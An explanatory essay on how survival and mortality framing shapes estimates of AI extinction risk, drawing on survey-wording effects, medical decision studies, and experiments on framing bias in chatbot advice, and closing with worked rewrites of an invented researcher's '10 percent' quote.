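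Grace replies that it's important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask about it, alongside other questions. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't answer the charge that the wording steers people. The variation between versions is better evidence on that charge, and it suggests that wording can change a median by a factor of about two. That is a substantial effect, but much smaller than the change among the college graduates. The results also give some reason to doubt that van Erven's remedy would lower the estimates, because the version that named a mechanism had the higher median.

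Everyone in these groups still received a question about extinction, so comparing them cannot reveal an effect that all the versions share. Estimates might be lower if researchers listed the risks that concern them most before giving probabilities. The survey also does not show how people who didn't respond would have answered. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14 percent took part. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher who was invited but did not respond, suspects that people who want to be heard are more likely to reply. She also notes that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

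Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, which describes the 2024 results as "coming soon".

People who reuse a survey question can change it without meaning to. Kestin and Soares used the 5 percent question at Harvard, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4 percent. The middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea. It's unclear whether such details explain half of the audience's high starting estimate or none of it, because the people who chose to attend also differed from AI researchers.

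### Do "survive" and "die" add up?

*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* is a rare study, set in intensive care, in which researchers randomly chose whether to ask about survival or death. The choice affected the accuracy of patients' relatives and other representatives, but not that of doctors. The finding about doctors has limited generality because all their predictions, for 118 patients, came from five senior physicians, eight trainee specialists and 18 residents.

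Answers that are accurate in this sense can still fail to add up to 100 percent. Suppose a relative says 60 percent when asked about a patient's chance of survival and 20 percent when asked about the same patient's chance of death. The relative may rank patients well in both frames, but the two answers total only 80 percent.

Many of the relatives asked about survival put the chance at 100 percent, and many of those asked about death put it at 0 percent, which is the same prediction. But 45 of the 118 patients died in the hospital. Hope seems to have led many relatives to the same mistaken certainty under either question. The comparison of accuracy does not show whether the less certain answers also matched.

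Since chance decided which question people got, the two groups' averages should add up to about 100 percent:

Average for "survive" + average for "die" = 100

The same test could be run for AI by asking half of a sample for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and the other half for the chance that it does not. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, detecting a 3-point departure from 100 in the sum of the two groups' average answers would take around 1,460 people in each half. Researchers should not ask the second half whether "humanity survives", since that also depends on other dangers.

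We can't confidently predict the outcome from medical results. Relatives in a hospital have a patient they love and some information from a doctor, while most people asked about AI have neither. If the two averages added up to 90 instead of 100, the 10-point gap would be as large as the estimate that made headlines in September.

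## Do AI assistants give different advice when the frame changes?

Someone who hears about a 10 percent risk can now ask an AI chatbot what to make of it. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that in June 2026, 34 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and a fifth used them to help understand lab results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29 percent use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. A chatbot could help by stating the risk in both frames. But if its advice depends on the wording of the question, someone looking for a second opinion will get advice shaped by the frame they already had.

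A chatbot can also introduce a new frame. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarize news interviews and product reviews for *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* The summary's tone differed from the original's in about 22 percent of cases. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The study didn't test whether readers reacted to the changes in tone.

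### GPT-4 and the lung cancer choice

Wang and Redelmeier (2024) ran the first direct test with survival and mortality figures in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro ten medical cases, each designed to test a different bias, including a version of the 1982 lung cancer choice. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75 percent of its answers in the survival frame and 12 percent in the mortality frame. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that Gemini showed no framing effect in this case.

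Petrova compares GPT-4's 63-point gap with a 34-point gap in earlier research on physicians. The 34-point figure also appears in the popular version of the lung cancer study. If it does come from the 1982 experiment, the comparison is inexact, because those physicians chose as if they were the patient, while GPT-4 was advising someone else.

The models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. These details made little difference, so the result is more like asking one respondent 500 times than surveying 500 doctors. A general weakness with probabilities probably did not cause the framing effect, since GPT-4 corrected almost perfectly for false positives in another of the ten cases. GPT-4 may have reproduced a pattern from its training text, which probably included many accounts of the original study.

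In a follow-up study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added a sentence asking the model to "keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning". Its answers became 50 percent longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9 percent. That figure covers all ten biases, so the warning could have reduced framing effects by more or less than that. Readers may also think an answer is more careful than it is because it discusses bias at length.

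### The same odds in 240 decisions

A single famous medical problem tests only a narrow range of decisions. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health care, finance, education and careers, and law. They presented each scenario in every combination of four chances of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts.

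In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The odds are the same in both versions, but the gain wording gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

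The seven models produced 6,644 complete groups, each containing one model's answers to all three wordings of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 percent of these groups, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Rise in risk rating with loss wording |
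|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 percent | 0 percent | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini raises the average considerably. The other six models changed their recommendation in about 27 percent of groups.

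When the advice changed, the loss wording nearly always made it more cautious. In 1,301 groups the advice went from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92 percent of all the changes. A shift from "uncertain" to "no" is milder than a flip between "yes" and "no", but it could settle the decision for someone who is already hesitating.

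The explanations also changed. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had prompted each answer. They judged that answers to the loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale) and were more direct about what the user should do.

Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings most when a good outcome was least likely. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20 percent, 0.29 at 40 percent, 0.21 at 60 percent and 0.11 at 80 percent. The earlier prospect theory calculation predicted this pattern. People showed the opposite pattern in the drug experiment on replication rates, where the frame mattered most when success was very likely. The contrast may come from the task, since the models were rating risk while the people were choosing between drugs.

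Some of the change in advice might be reasonable. A user who writes that a plan has "an 80 percent chance of not working" may be revealing doubts about it, and an assistant that takes those doubts into account could give advice that suits the user better. This is information leakage again, with a model instead of a person receiving the information. It justifies the higher risk ratings less well, because the prompt already states the odds.

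### Do instructions or a standard format help?

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect in three of the models, using 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style. As a baseline for the other results, they repeated prompts without changing them and found that a model's recommendations disagreed 7.1 percent of the time.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed between frames |
|---|---|
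| Conversational wording | 34.2 percent |
| With an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording | 22.8 percent |
| With the odds in a standard form that gives both probabilities | 6.7 percent |

The instruction removed about a third of the changes, and the standard form, a dual frame that states both probabilities, reduced them to the baseline. The standard form was almost certain to do this because it makes the gain and loss versions of a question identical. The only differences left are the random ones that arise when anyone asks a model the same question twice.

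The method is still useful because software could rewrite a user's question this way before the model sees it. But it doesn't show that a dual frame leads to better advice, since a model might give the same bad recommendation every time. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish consistency from quality.

The conversational prompts also changed which models looked consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation changed in 14.1 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 32.0 percent, although Claude had been the more consistent of the two in the main test. Small differences in the first table are therefore a poor reason to prefer one chatbot over another.

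Frames seem to matter less when a model has evidence to report. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Is X safe for Y?" or "Is X dangerous for Y?". Pairs of answers to oppositely worded questions reached the same conclusion 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when a model answered the same positive question twice, so most of the inconsistency had nothing to do with the frame. The gap grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pushing one view. These questions aren't exact complements, as a 60 percent chance of survival and a 40 percent chance of death are. They also ask mainly what the trials found, which leaves less room for judgment than a request for advice.

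### Are models more easily swayed than people?

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models and 198 students four problems much like the 600-person disease problem, each with a safe option and a gamble. Before choosing, a model or student could open as many as four information cards about the options. In some runs, the models had to choose without any cards. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

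| Model | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 percent | 5 percent | 79 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 percent | 28 percent | 69 points | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 percent | 38 percent | 62 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 percent | 23 percent | 60 points | 66 points |
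| GPT-4o | 100 percent | 59 percent | 41 points | 6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 percent | 70 percent | 27 points | 7 points |

Among students who opened no cards or one, 69 percent chose the safe option with gain wording and 49 percent with loss wording, a gap of 19 points. Every model had a larger gap, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The students saw the outbreak and a reserve fund only as gains, and a storm and a wildfire only as losses, always in that order, so their gap reflects topic and fatigue as well as wording. The gap in the original disease problem, 50 points, falls in the middle of the models' range.

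A clearer difference is that the models answered more uniformly than the students. With gain wording and no cards, the models chose the safe option 83 to 100 percent of the time, while about a third of the students gambled. A popular chatbot could push nearly all its users toward the same choice, whereas people who hear the same frame still disagree with each other.

Students who opened two or more cards showed no clear gap between the frames, but they chose how much to read, so the cards may not be the reason. When models read more, the gap shrank in all but one case, though it was reliably within 10 points in only 2 of 18. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have pushed models toward the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

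None of these six models worked through the problem before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied 20 models and 360 people, and reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems first, appeared much steadier. They mostly picked the option with the better average payoff, and switching between gains and losses barely changed their choices. Conversational models were less consistent than people.

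This is weak evidence about frames because the loss version changed the facts, turning an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000 into an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000. The measure also defines consistency as reversing choices when gains become losses, so someone who chooses the safe option with gains and gambles with losses, as most people did in the disease problem, would count as perfectly consistent.

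Reasoning did not prevent models from changing their advice when the frame changed. The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the successor to GPT-5. In Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both changed their recommendations in about a third of the groups. A likely explanation is that a model can calculate the average payoff of a bet, while a question about a treatment or a career doesn't say how much each outcome is worth.

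### When the choice stays the same

Counting only a model's choices can hide a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a decision model that gives other software a choice and a probability for each option instead of written advice. On the original disease problem, Jev chose the certain program 100 percent of the time with gain wording and 97 percent with loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by about 34 percentage points.

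A change in probability caused by wording matters if a program acts only above some threshold, such as 80 percent, and otherwise refers the decision to a person. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points. The result from the famous version therefore didn't predict even the direction of the effect in a similar problem.

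### Asking a model about extinction

None of these experiments asked a model about a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Zhang and colleagues' loss wording described only a good outcome not happening, with no mention of death. It changed the risk ratings least at the high end of the tested range of probabilities for the good outcome. A 10 percent risk makes the good outcome 90 percent likely, which is just past that end. If the trend continued, the frame would have little effect on how risky a model rated AI.

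The word "extinction" could make the difference larger. In Chandramouli and Gernand, after GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read cards, most of their remaining gap came from the one scenario with the phrase "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 66 percent, compared with at least 96.7 percent in every other scenario. The mention of death may have caused this, or the models may have recognized a textbook problem.

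Developers have released newer, stronger models than the ones these studies tested. Chandramouli and Gernand used one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, to paraphrase their scenarios but did not test it. Newer models may be less affected by framing, though GPT-5 changed its advice slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Anyone can check a current model by asking how worried to be about "a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction" and, in a separate conversation, about "a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause human extinction". Each question needs several tries because answers to the same wording will vary a little.

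## How should the chance of AI catastrophe be stated?

A speaker who doesn't want to pick a frame can give both numbers: "There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and a 90 percent chance that it does not." Doctors are often advised to do this. In *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, Gigerenzer (2014) recommends it to keep a message neutral and writes that framing effects tend to disappear when people get full information. But the three studies he cites are about choices like the 600-person disease problem, and DeKay later found an effect of about 10 points even with full descriptions. The evidence suggests that giving both numbers for a medical risk is useful but not neutral.

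### Does a dual frame land in the middle?

O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, studied the preferences of 208 visitors to an open house at the Ontario Cancer Institute and 216 nursing students. They described cancer drugs by the chance of surviving, the chance of dying, or both. The framing effect came mainly from whether the description included the word "survive", so the mixed description worked more like the survival frame than the mortality frame. The effect also ran opposite to the researchers' prediction, which shows how hard it is to predict the direction of a framing effect.

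*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* reports that the mixed frame worked like the survival frame in O'Connor's 1989 experiment too. The Decision Lab's *Framing influences treatment preferences*, which appears to summarize the same experiment, adds that the mortality frame put people off the toxic treatment when the chance of living was below 50 percent. If the same limit applied to AI, the mortality frame would matter for a p(doom) above 50 percent but not for one of 10 percent.

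*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* gives the most detailed figures, based on usable answers from 404 Chinese medical students. In the scenario, 50 of 100 patients survive surgery and 40 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation therapy and 20 are alive after five years. Students answered on a scale from 1 (confident choice of radiation) to 6 (confident choice of surgery).

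| Task | Survival frame | Dual frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

In both tasks, the dual frame's results were closer to the survival frame's than to the mortality frame's. Among students advising a patient, the dual-frame average was about 70 percent of the way from the mortality average to the survival average. The remaining gap of 0.38 points has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the dual frame may have had the same effect as the survival frame or a somewhat less favorable one.

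The frame had a clear effect only on advice to someone else. This may be the more relevant result for AI policy because voters also decide partly for other people, although the students were imagining one patient rather than a population.

We can't predict from these studies how people will respond to a dual frame about AI. If the word "survive" makes a mixed medical statement sound like a positive one, people may respond differently to the exact AI version, because "a 90 percent chance that it does not" leaves out that word and the only vivid word in the sentence is "extinction". Changing the second half to "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" would add "survives" but wouldn't account for other causes of extinction.

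Dual frames may also help people understand a risk. Armstrong and colleagues gave 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia graphs of survival, mortality, or both. People who saw both, or only survival, answered questions about the graphs more accurately than people who saw only mortality. This is a reason to avoid showing mortality graphs alone, but it isn't evidence that adding a mortality graph to a survival graph improves understanding.

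Extra information can make a risk harder to understand. In one experiment included in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, people read the overall chance of survival more accurately from a picture that showed only survivors than from one that also showed deaths by cause. In another, people found four ways of expressing the same benefit more confusing together than separately. A speaker can easily state both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it, but should hesitate before adding a third or fourth version of the same number.

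### The trials with Cochrane summaries

Cochrane publishes plain-language summaries of its medical reviews for the public. Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020), in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, tested two changes to how these summaries present numbers.

In the first trial, 91 first-year medical students in Croatia each read three summaries. One group read statements such as "The treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the other read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10. The students' total effectiveness ratings for the three summaries, which could range from 3 to 30, averaged 15.8 with the positive wording and 17.3 with the negative wording.

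That difference is in the unexpected direction and could be due to chance. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.3 points in favor of the positive wording to 3.4 points in favor of the negative wording. Although the trial was small, it nearly rules out the usual advantage of positive wording. The students also understood the two versions about equally well.

One likely reason is that they were given more than a number. Each summary was up to 500 words long and explained why the topic mattered and how good the evidence was. If so, a few sentences of context could reduce the effect of framing more than carefully balancing the frames would. But these summaries described whether treatments worked, not whether people died, and the trial didn't test a shorter version.

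In the second trial, 245 students and patients read some results as percentages and others as frequencies, such as "4 out of 10 people", then had to recognize each result in the other format. Buljan and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between the two formats, but the statistical support for "no difference" was weak.

### What official guidance recommends

Patient decision aids are leaflets, websites and other tools that help people choose between treatments. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration has worked on standards for them since 2003. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) introduces an evidence update of 13 articles, and *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists the IPDAS items on probability. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service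 in England, and Britain's Patient Information Forum (PIF) also advise on how to present risks.

Climate scientists have borrowed the medical example. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warned that people interpret a 10 percent chance of dying more negatively than a 90 percent chance of surviving.

In 2020, Blastland and colleagues published five more general rules for communicating evidence. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues summarized and tested them in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* (Danopoulos, Aston and colleagues, 2025) turns the rules into 25 questions for judging policy recommendations in scientific papers.

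| Source | Advice on frames | Other advice relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| IPDAS | Show both survival and death rates | Use the same denominator and time period throughout, and describe uncertainty |
| NICE | Consider combining numbers and pictures so people see both frames at once | Use numbers if they are available |
| PIF | Consider both frames, as in "3 out of 100" and "97 out of 100" | Don't give a relative risk by itself |
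| Mastrandrea and colleagues | Consider giving the chances both of dying and of surviving | Cover the full set of outcomes, and explain the basis for a judgment |
| Blastland and colleagues | No specific rule on survival and mortality; inform, don't persuade, and offer balance | State uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings |
| Danopoulos and colleagues | Avoid emotive language | Consider leaving current policy unchanged, and consider precaution |

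This agreement is stronger than the evidence for it. Mastrandrea and colleagues support their warning with Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article on prospect theory, which is about gambles, not survival rates. Cochrane's reviewers recommended a balanced presentation because they had no evidence that either frame was better, and called it only "likely to be the safest approach", as Medical Xpress reports. The better argument for the dual frame is that listeners don't have to do the subtraction and speakers can't give them only the more convenient number.

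The rule about emotive language allows the word "extinction" if that is the outcome the forecaster means. Danopoulos and colleagues define emotive language as wording meant to provoke an undue emotional response with unsubstantiated statements, and "extinction" is the plain name of the outcome. By their definition, "AI will wipe us out" is emotive when the forecaster's estimate is 10 percent.

### May a speaker choose the frame that moves people?

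Blastland's first rule expresses the ethical view that a communicator should supply the evidence and leave the decision to the audience. This view fits best in medicine, where the law often requires doctors to tell patients about the risks and benefits of their treatments, as Kerr and colleagues note. A patient who agrees to an operation without understanding that it might be fatal hasn't given informed consent.

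Individuals can't opt out of a shared risk, so the nearest equivalent to a patient's consent is a collective decision. Kerr and colleagues think that civil servants and outside experts should give policymakers a balanced account of the options, and that voters need clear evidence before a referendum. For AI, this would mean telling legislators and voters, before they decide, how likely a catastrophe is, how likely it is to be avoided and what the downsides of the alternatives are. A company that creates the risk arguably has a stronger duty to inform than a surgeon does, because the people it exposes didn't ask to take the risk.

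The strongest objection is that leaving a choice open isn't neutral when the choice endangers others. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* that free societies respect risky choices, such as riding a motorcycle, if they don't harm others. They find persuasion easier to justify against drunk driving. Someone who believes that a company may kill everyone has no reason to treat its plans as a matter of personal taste.

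Some people therefore think a warning should lead with the danger. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (ConservationBytes, 2019) argues that the IPCC's careful vocabulary makes its findings sound tepid. It compares a plane with a 66 to 100 percent chance of crashing to one with a 99 to 100 percent chance. Both ranges fit the IPCC's term "likely", so a reader may assume a much lower risk than scientists mean. The article also objects that the scale has no category for certainty, although Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state findings with overwhelming evidence as plain facts. An AI researcher could similarly worry that people who hear "a 90 percent chance that it does not" will ignore the warning.

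Oxman and colleagues say persuasion is easier to justify when the risk or the harm to others is greater, and harder to justify when it is less certain that the recommended action does more good than harm. The first two considerations could hardly be stronger for AI, but the third is a serious obstacle. Oxman and colleagues argue that health authorities should be confident that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons for persuading. Advocates of a long pause in AI development can't yet claim that agreement. However, Oxman and colleagues allow precaution against credible and urgent threats if the response is proportionate and the speaker is open about the justification.

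Kerr and colleagues ran two experiments comparing the effects of persuasive and balanced messages. In the first, 2,928 British adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Those who read a balanced message trusted it about as much as others trusted a persuasive one, and were just as willing to get vaccinated. People with negative views of the vaccines trusted the balanced message more. In the second, a persuasive text about nuclear power won more support for nuclear power than a balanced text did, but readers trusted it less. A campaigner on AI might accept less trust in return for more support, but losing trust would do more harm to a scientist who expects to advise the public for years.

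The third position is that leading with death frightens people without helping them. Many patients seem to agree. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes a study in which 25 of 26 participants preferred positive framing and the other preferred both positive and negative framing. In a larger study, 43 percent preferred positive statements and 33 percent preferred negative ones. Oxman and colleagues add that scare tactics about HIV and AIDS contributed to stigma.

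But people may prefer gentler wording even if it doesn't inform them better, and patients need to know about the risk of death to give consent, even if they would rather not hear it. A kind doctor can say "90 percent survive" first and still mention the 10 percent who die. With AI, listeners may not know that there is a danger at all, so introducing it as "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" would confuse them and might alarm them more. Naming the danger also may not frighten people much, since the closest climate experiment found no detectable difference in concern.

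When the aim is to inform, it is most reasonable to name the catastrophe and its chance first and give the chance of avoiding it right after, because the second figure makes no sense until the listener knows what might happen. Putting the danger first could still bias listeners, as query theory would predict, and an experiment could test this by reversing the order. Someone who wants to persuade may spend more time on the danger, but should keep the number and be open about the purpose, so that the audience can make allowances for it. The UK's Food Standards Agency draws a similar line between an "honest broker", who presents evidence as neutrally as possible, and an "issue advocate", who argues for a position.

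### What a complete statement includes

An estimate should first specify the outcome and any important possibilities outside it, such as disasters that kill billions but leave survivors. A p(doom) figure alone leaves both unspecified. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise advise authors to consider the whole range of outcomes, including unlikely extremes. When restated in the other frame, an estimate of "more than 10 percent" must become "less than 90 percent", not "90 percent".

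A probability also needs a time span and an assumption about what people do in the meantime. Under IPDAS standards, the risks of all options should cover the same time period, so that patients don't compare a one-year risk with a five-year risk. Gigerenzer points out that a patient considering surgery also needs to know the prospects without it. For AI, the corresponding question is how high the risk would be under a different policy.

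Keeping to one number format matters more than which format is used. If one estimate is given as "10 percent" and the next as "1 in 8", readers must convert before they can compare them. The public's answers changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands when the question asked for a "1 in X" answer after a list of examples. Percentages suit a single event better than the natural frequencies that Cochrane recommends for patients, because readers of "10 out of 100" may wonder "100 what?". Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers because, as Juanchich and colleagues found, they can make scientists seem to disagree.

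Pictures have the same problem. A doctor can follow NICE's suggestion by showing a patient a grid of 100 human figures with 10 shaded, which presents both frames at once. For extinction, the same grid would wrongly suggest that AI kills a tenth of humanity. Each symbol would have to stand for a possible future of the whole world, with everyone dead in 10 of the 100. A pie chart labeled "AI causes extinction" and "AI does not cause extinction" would be simpler.

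Readers also need to know whose estimate it is and what it is based on. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* warns that expert advice can mislead people who don't know its basis, because experts may have conflicts of interest and frequently disagree. This applies to AI researchers who work for the companies they warn about, and to those who raise money by warning of catastrophe.

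Mastrandrea and colleagues are stricter, and would reserve a single probability for cases in which authors have high confidence. When a process is poorly understood, they would have authors rate the evidence from "limited" to "robust" and the agreement from "low" to "high" instead. Authors who followed these rules in a chapter on extinction through AI might write only "limited evidence, low agreement". This is close to Gold's view that researchers should warn people without giving a number. But readers who get no number will probably supply their own, and nobody can check whether it resembles the researcher's. Giving both the number and the two ratings avoids this problem and still shows how weak the basis for the number is.

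Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust in the number. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports two experiments on COVID-19 advice, in which people trusted an estimate of how well eye protection works less when told the evidence was low quality rather than high quality. That reaction is sensible, so it is no reason to leave the information out. A numerical range usually doesn't reduce trust, but Kerr and colleagues note that very wide ranges and vague remarks about "some uncertainty" sometimes do. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues studied this question outside the laboratory by running one of their five experiments on the BBC News website.

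A range also needs a label, because readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether it shows one forecaster's uncertainty or disagreement among several. "3 to 25 percent" could mean the values that one forecaster considers reasonable, or the lowest and highest estimates from a group whose members are each quite certain.

Finally, a speaker who describes a change in risk should give it in percentage points and in both frames. The Geneva surveys and *Describing treatment effects to patients*, the 2003 review of 40 experiments, both found that a treatment seems more attractive when its benefit is stated as a relative reduction.

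### Rewriting "a 10 percent chance AI kills everyone"

This kind of editing has been done before. AIHA's *Frequencies and Fact Boxes* describes how Kerr's team, for the vaccine experiment, replaced an official text that called the vaccine "safe and effective" with one meant to help people make an informed decision.

Suppose that Maria Lenz, an invented AI safety researcher, tells a reporter that there is "a 10 percent chance AI kills everyone". The reporter can't repair this sentence by editing alone, because most of the missing information is in Lenz's head. Asked what she means, Lenz says that she is thinking of human extinction by 2100 if companies go on developing AI much as they do now. She considers anything from 3 to 25 percent reasonable. The news report could then read:

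Maria Lenz, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10 percent, and the chance that it does not at 90 percent. The 90 percent includes futures in which humanity survives but loses control of AI, or in which a disaster kills billions of people. Lenz's estimate is a personal judgment and assumes that companies keep developing AI much as they do now. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the same risk at 3 percent, and forecasters with a strong record put it at about 0.4 percent.

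Lenz's name comes first because the number is her estimate. "Causes human extinction" replaces "kills everyone" only because Lenz confirmed it. The phrases differ slightly, since humans could go extinct without anyone being killed, for example if people could no longer have children. The original remark didn't include the date or the assumption about AI companies. Without them, a reader might think the number refers to next year, or to a risk that no policy could change.

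The second half of the first sentence gives the exact complement, worded as "does not" instead of "humanity survives" because Lenz was asked only about AI. The next sentence keeps readers from mistaking 90 percent for the chance of a good future. The comparison uses the tournament because it covered the same outcome and date. Quoting the full range of published estimates would also be accurate, but readers might conclude only that nobody knows anything.

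A headline is too short to include all this. "AI researcher sees 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" includes the speaker, the number, the outcome and the date. The first sentence of the article can then give the 90% chance that AI does not cause human extinction by that date.

An official who has to decide on a licensing rule needs more detail:

Lenz estimates a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 under current policy, and a 90 percent chance that it does not. Lenz considers values from 3 to 25 percent reasonable for the chance of extinction. The 90 percent includes 20 percentage points for a permanent loss of human control or a disaster that kills most people. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 3 percent chance of extinction through AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. The evidence is limited, and agreement is low. Lenz expects licensing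 of the largest AI models to lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 8 percent, and so raise the chance that AI does not cause extinction from 90 to 92 percent. This is also a personal judgment. Page 3 compares the costs of licensing with those of leaving the law unchanged.

The phrase "under current policy" makes the 10 percent a baseline, which the official needs to judge the licensing rule. The range is Lenz's, and the text states it separately from the disagreement between forecasters. The 20 percentage points matter because the rule might also change the outcomes they cover. The two ratings follow the IPCC's method and are there so that the official doesn't treat 0.38 percent as a precise measurement.

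The second paragraph gives the benefit in absolute terms and in both frames, so neither supporters nor opponents of licensing can pick the frame that suits them. It repeats that the figure is a judgment because a forecast of a rule's effect is even harder to check than the original estimate. The brief mentions costs because policymakers told the Winton Centre, which developed the five rules, that they wanted to know about financial costs and negative consequences as well as effectiveness. It leaves out "kills everyone" and any appeal to urgency because the word "extinction" already makes the stakes clear to the official.

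The survey question changes the most, because its purpose is elicitation:

> What do you think is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100? Human extinction means that no people are left alive anywhere. You may use decimals. If you have no idea, please choose "don't know".

The question no longer mentions Lenz or the 10 percent figure. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people's estimates can stick too closely to earlier values, and a pollster who mentioned an expert's figure would partly be measuring deference to the expert. The definition stops people from counting a terrible disaster with survivors as extinction. Allowing decimals helps those who think the chance is far below 1 percent, but the question gives no example such as "0.01" because an example could pull answers down. The "don't know" option gives people an alternative to writing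 50 percent when they have no idea.

A random half of the sample should get the question with "does not cause" in place of "causes". *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes an Indian survey that did something similar with questions about surviving and dying. The two versions had similar response rates, although people felt a little uncomfortable discussing their own deaths with an interviewer. Earlier studies of such questions had mixed results, and any effects they found were small.

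A pollster who can't split the sample could ask each person for both the chance of survival and the chance of catastrophe, and require the two to add up to 100 percent. Respondents would then see the whole range of outcomes before answering, but the pollster could no longer tell whether the wording had influenced them.
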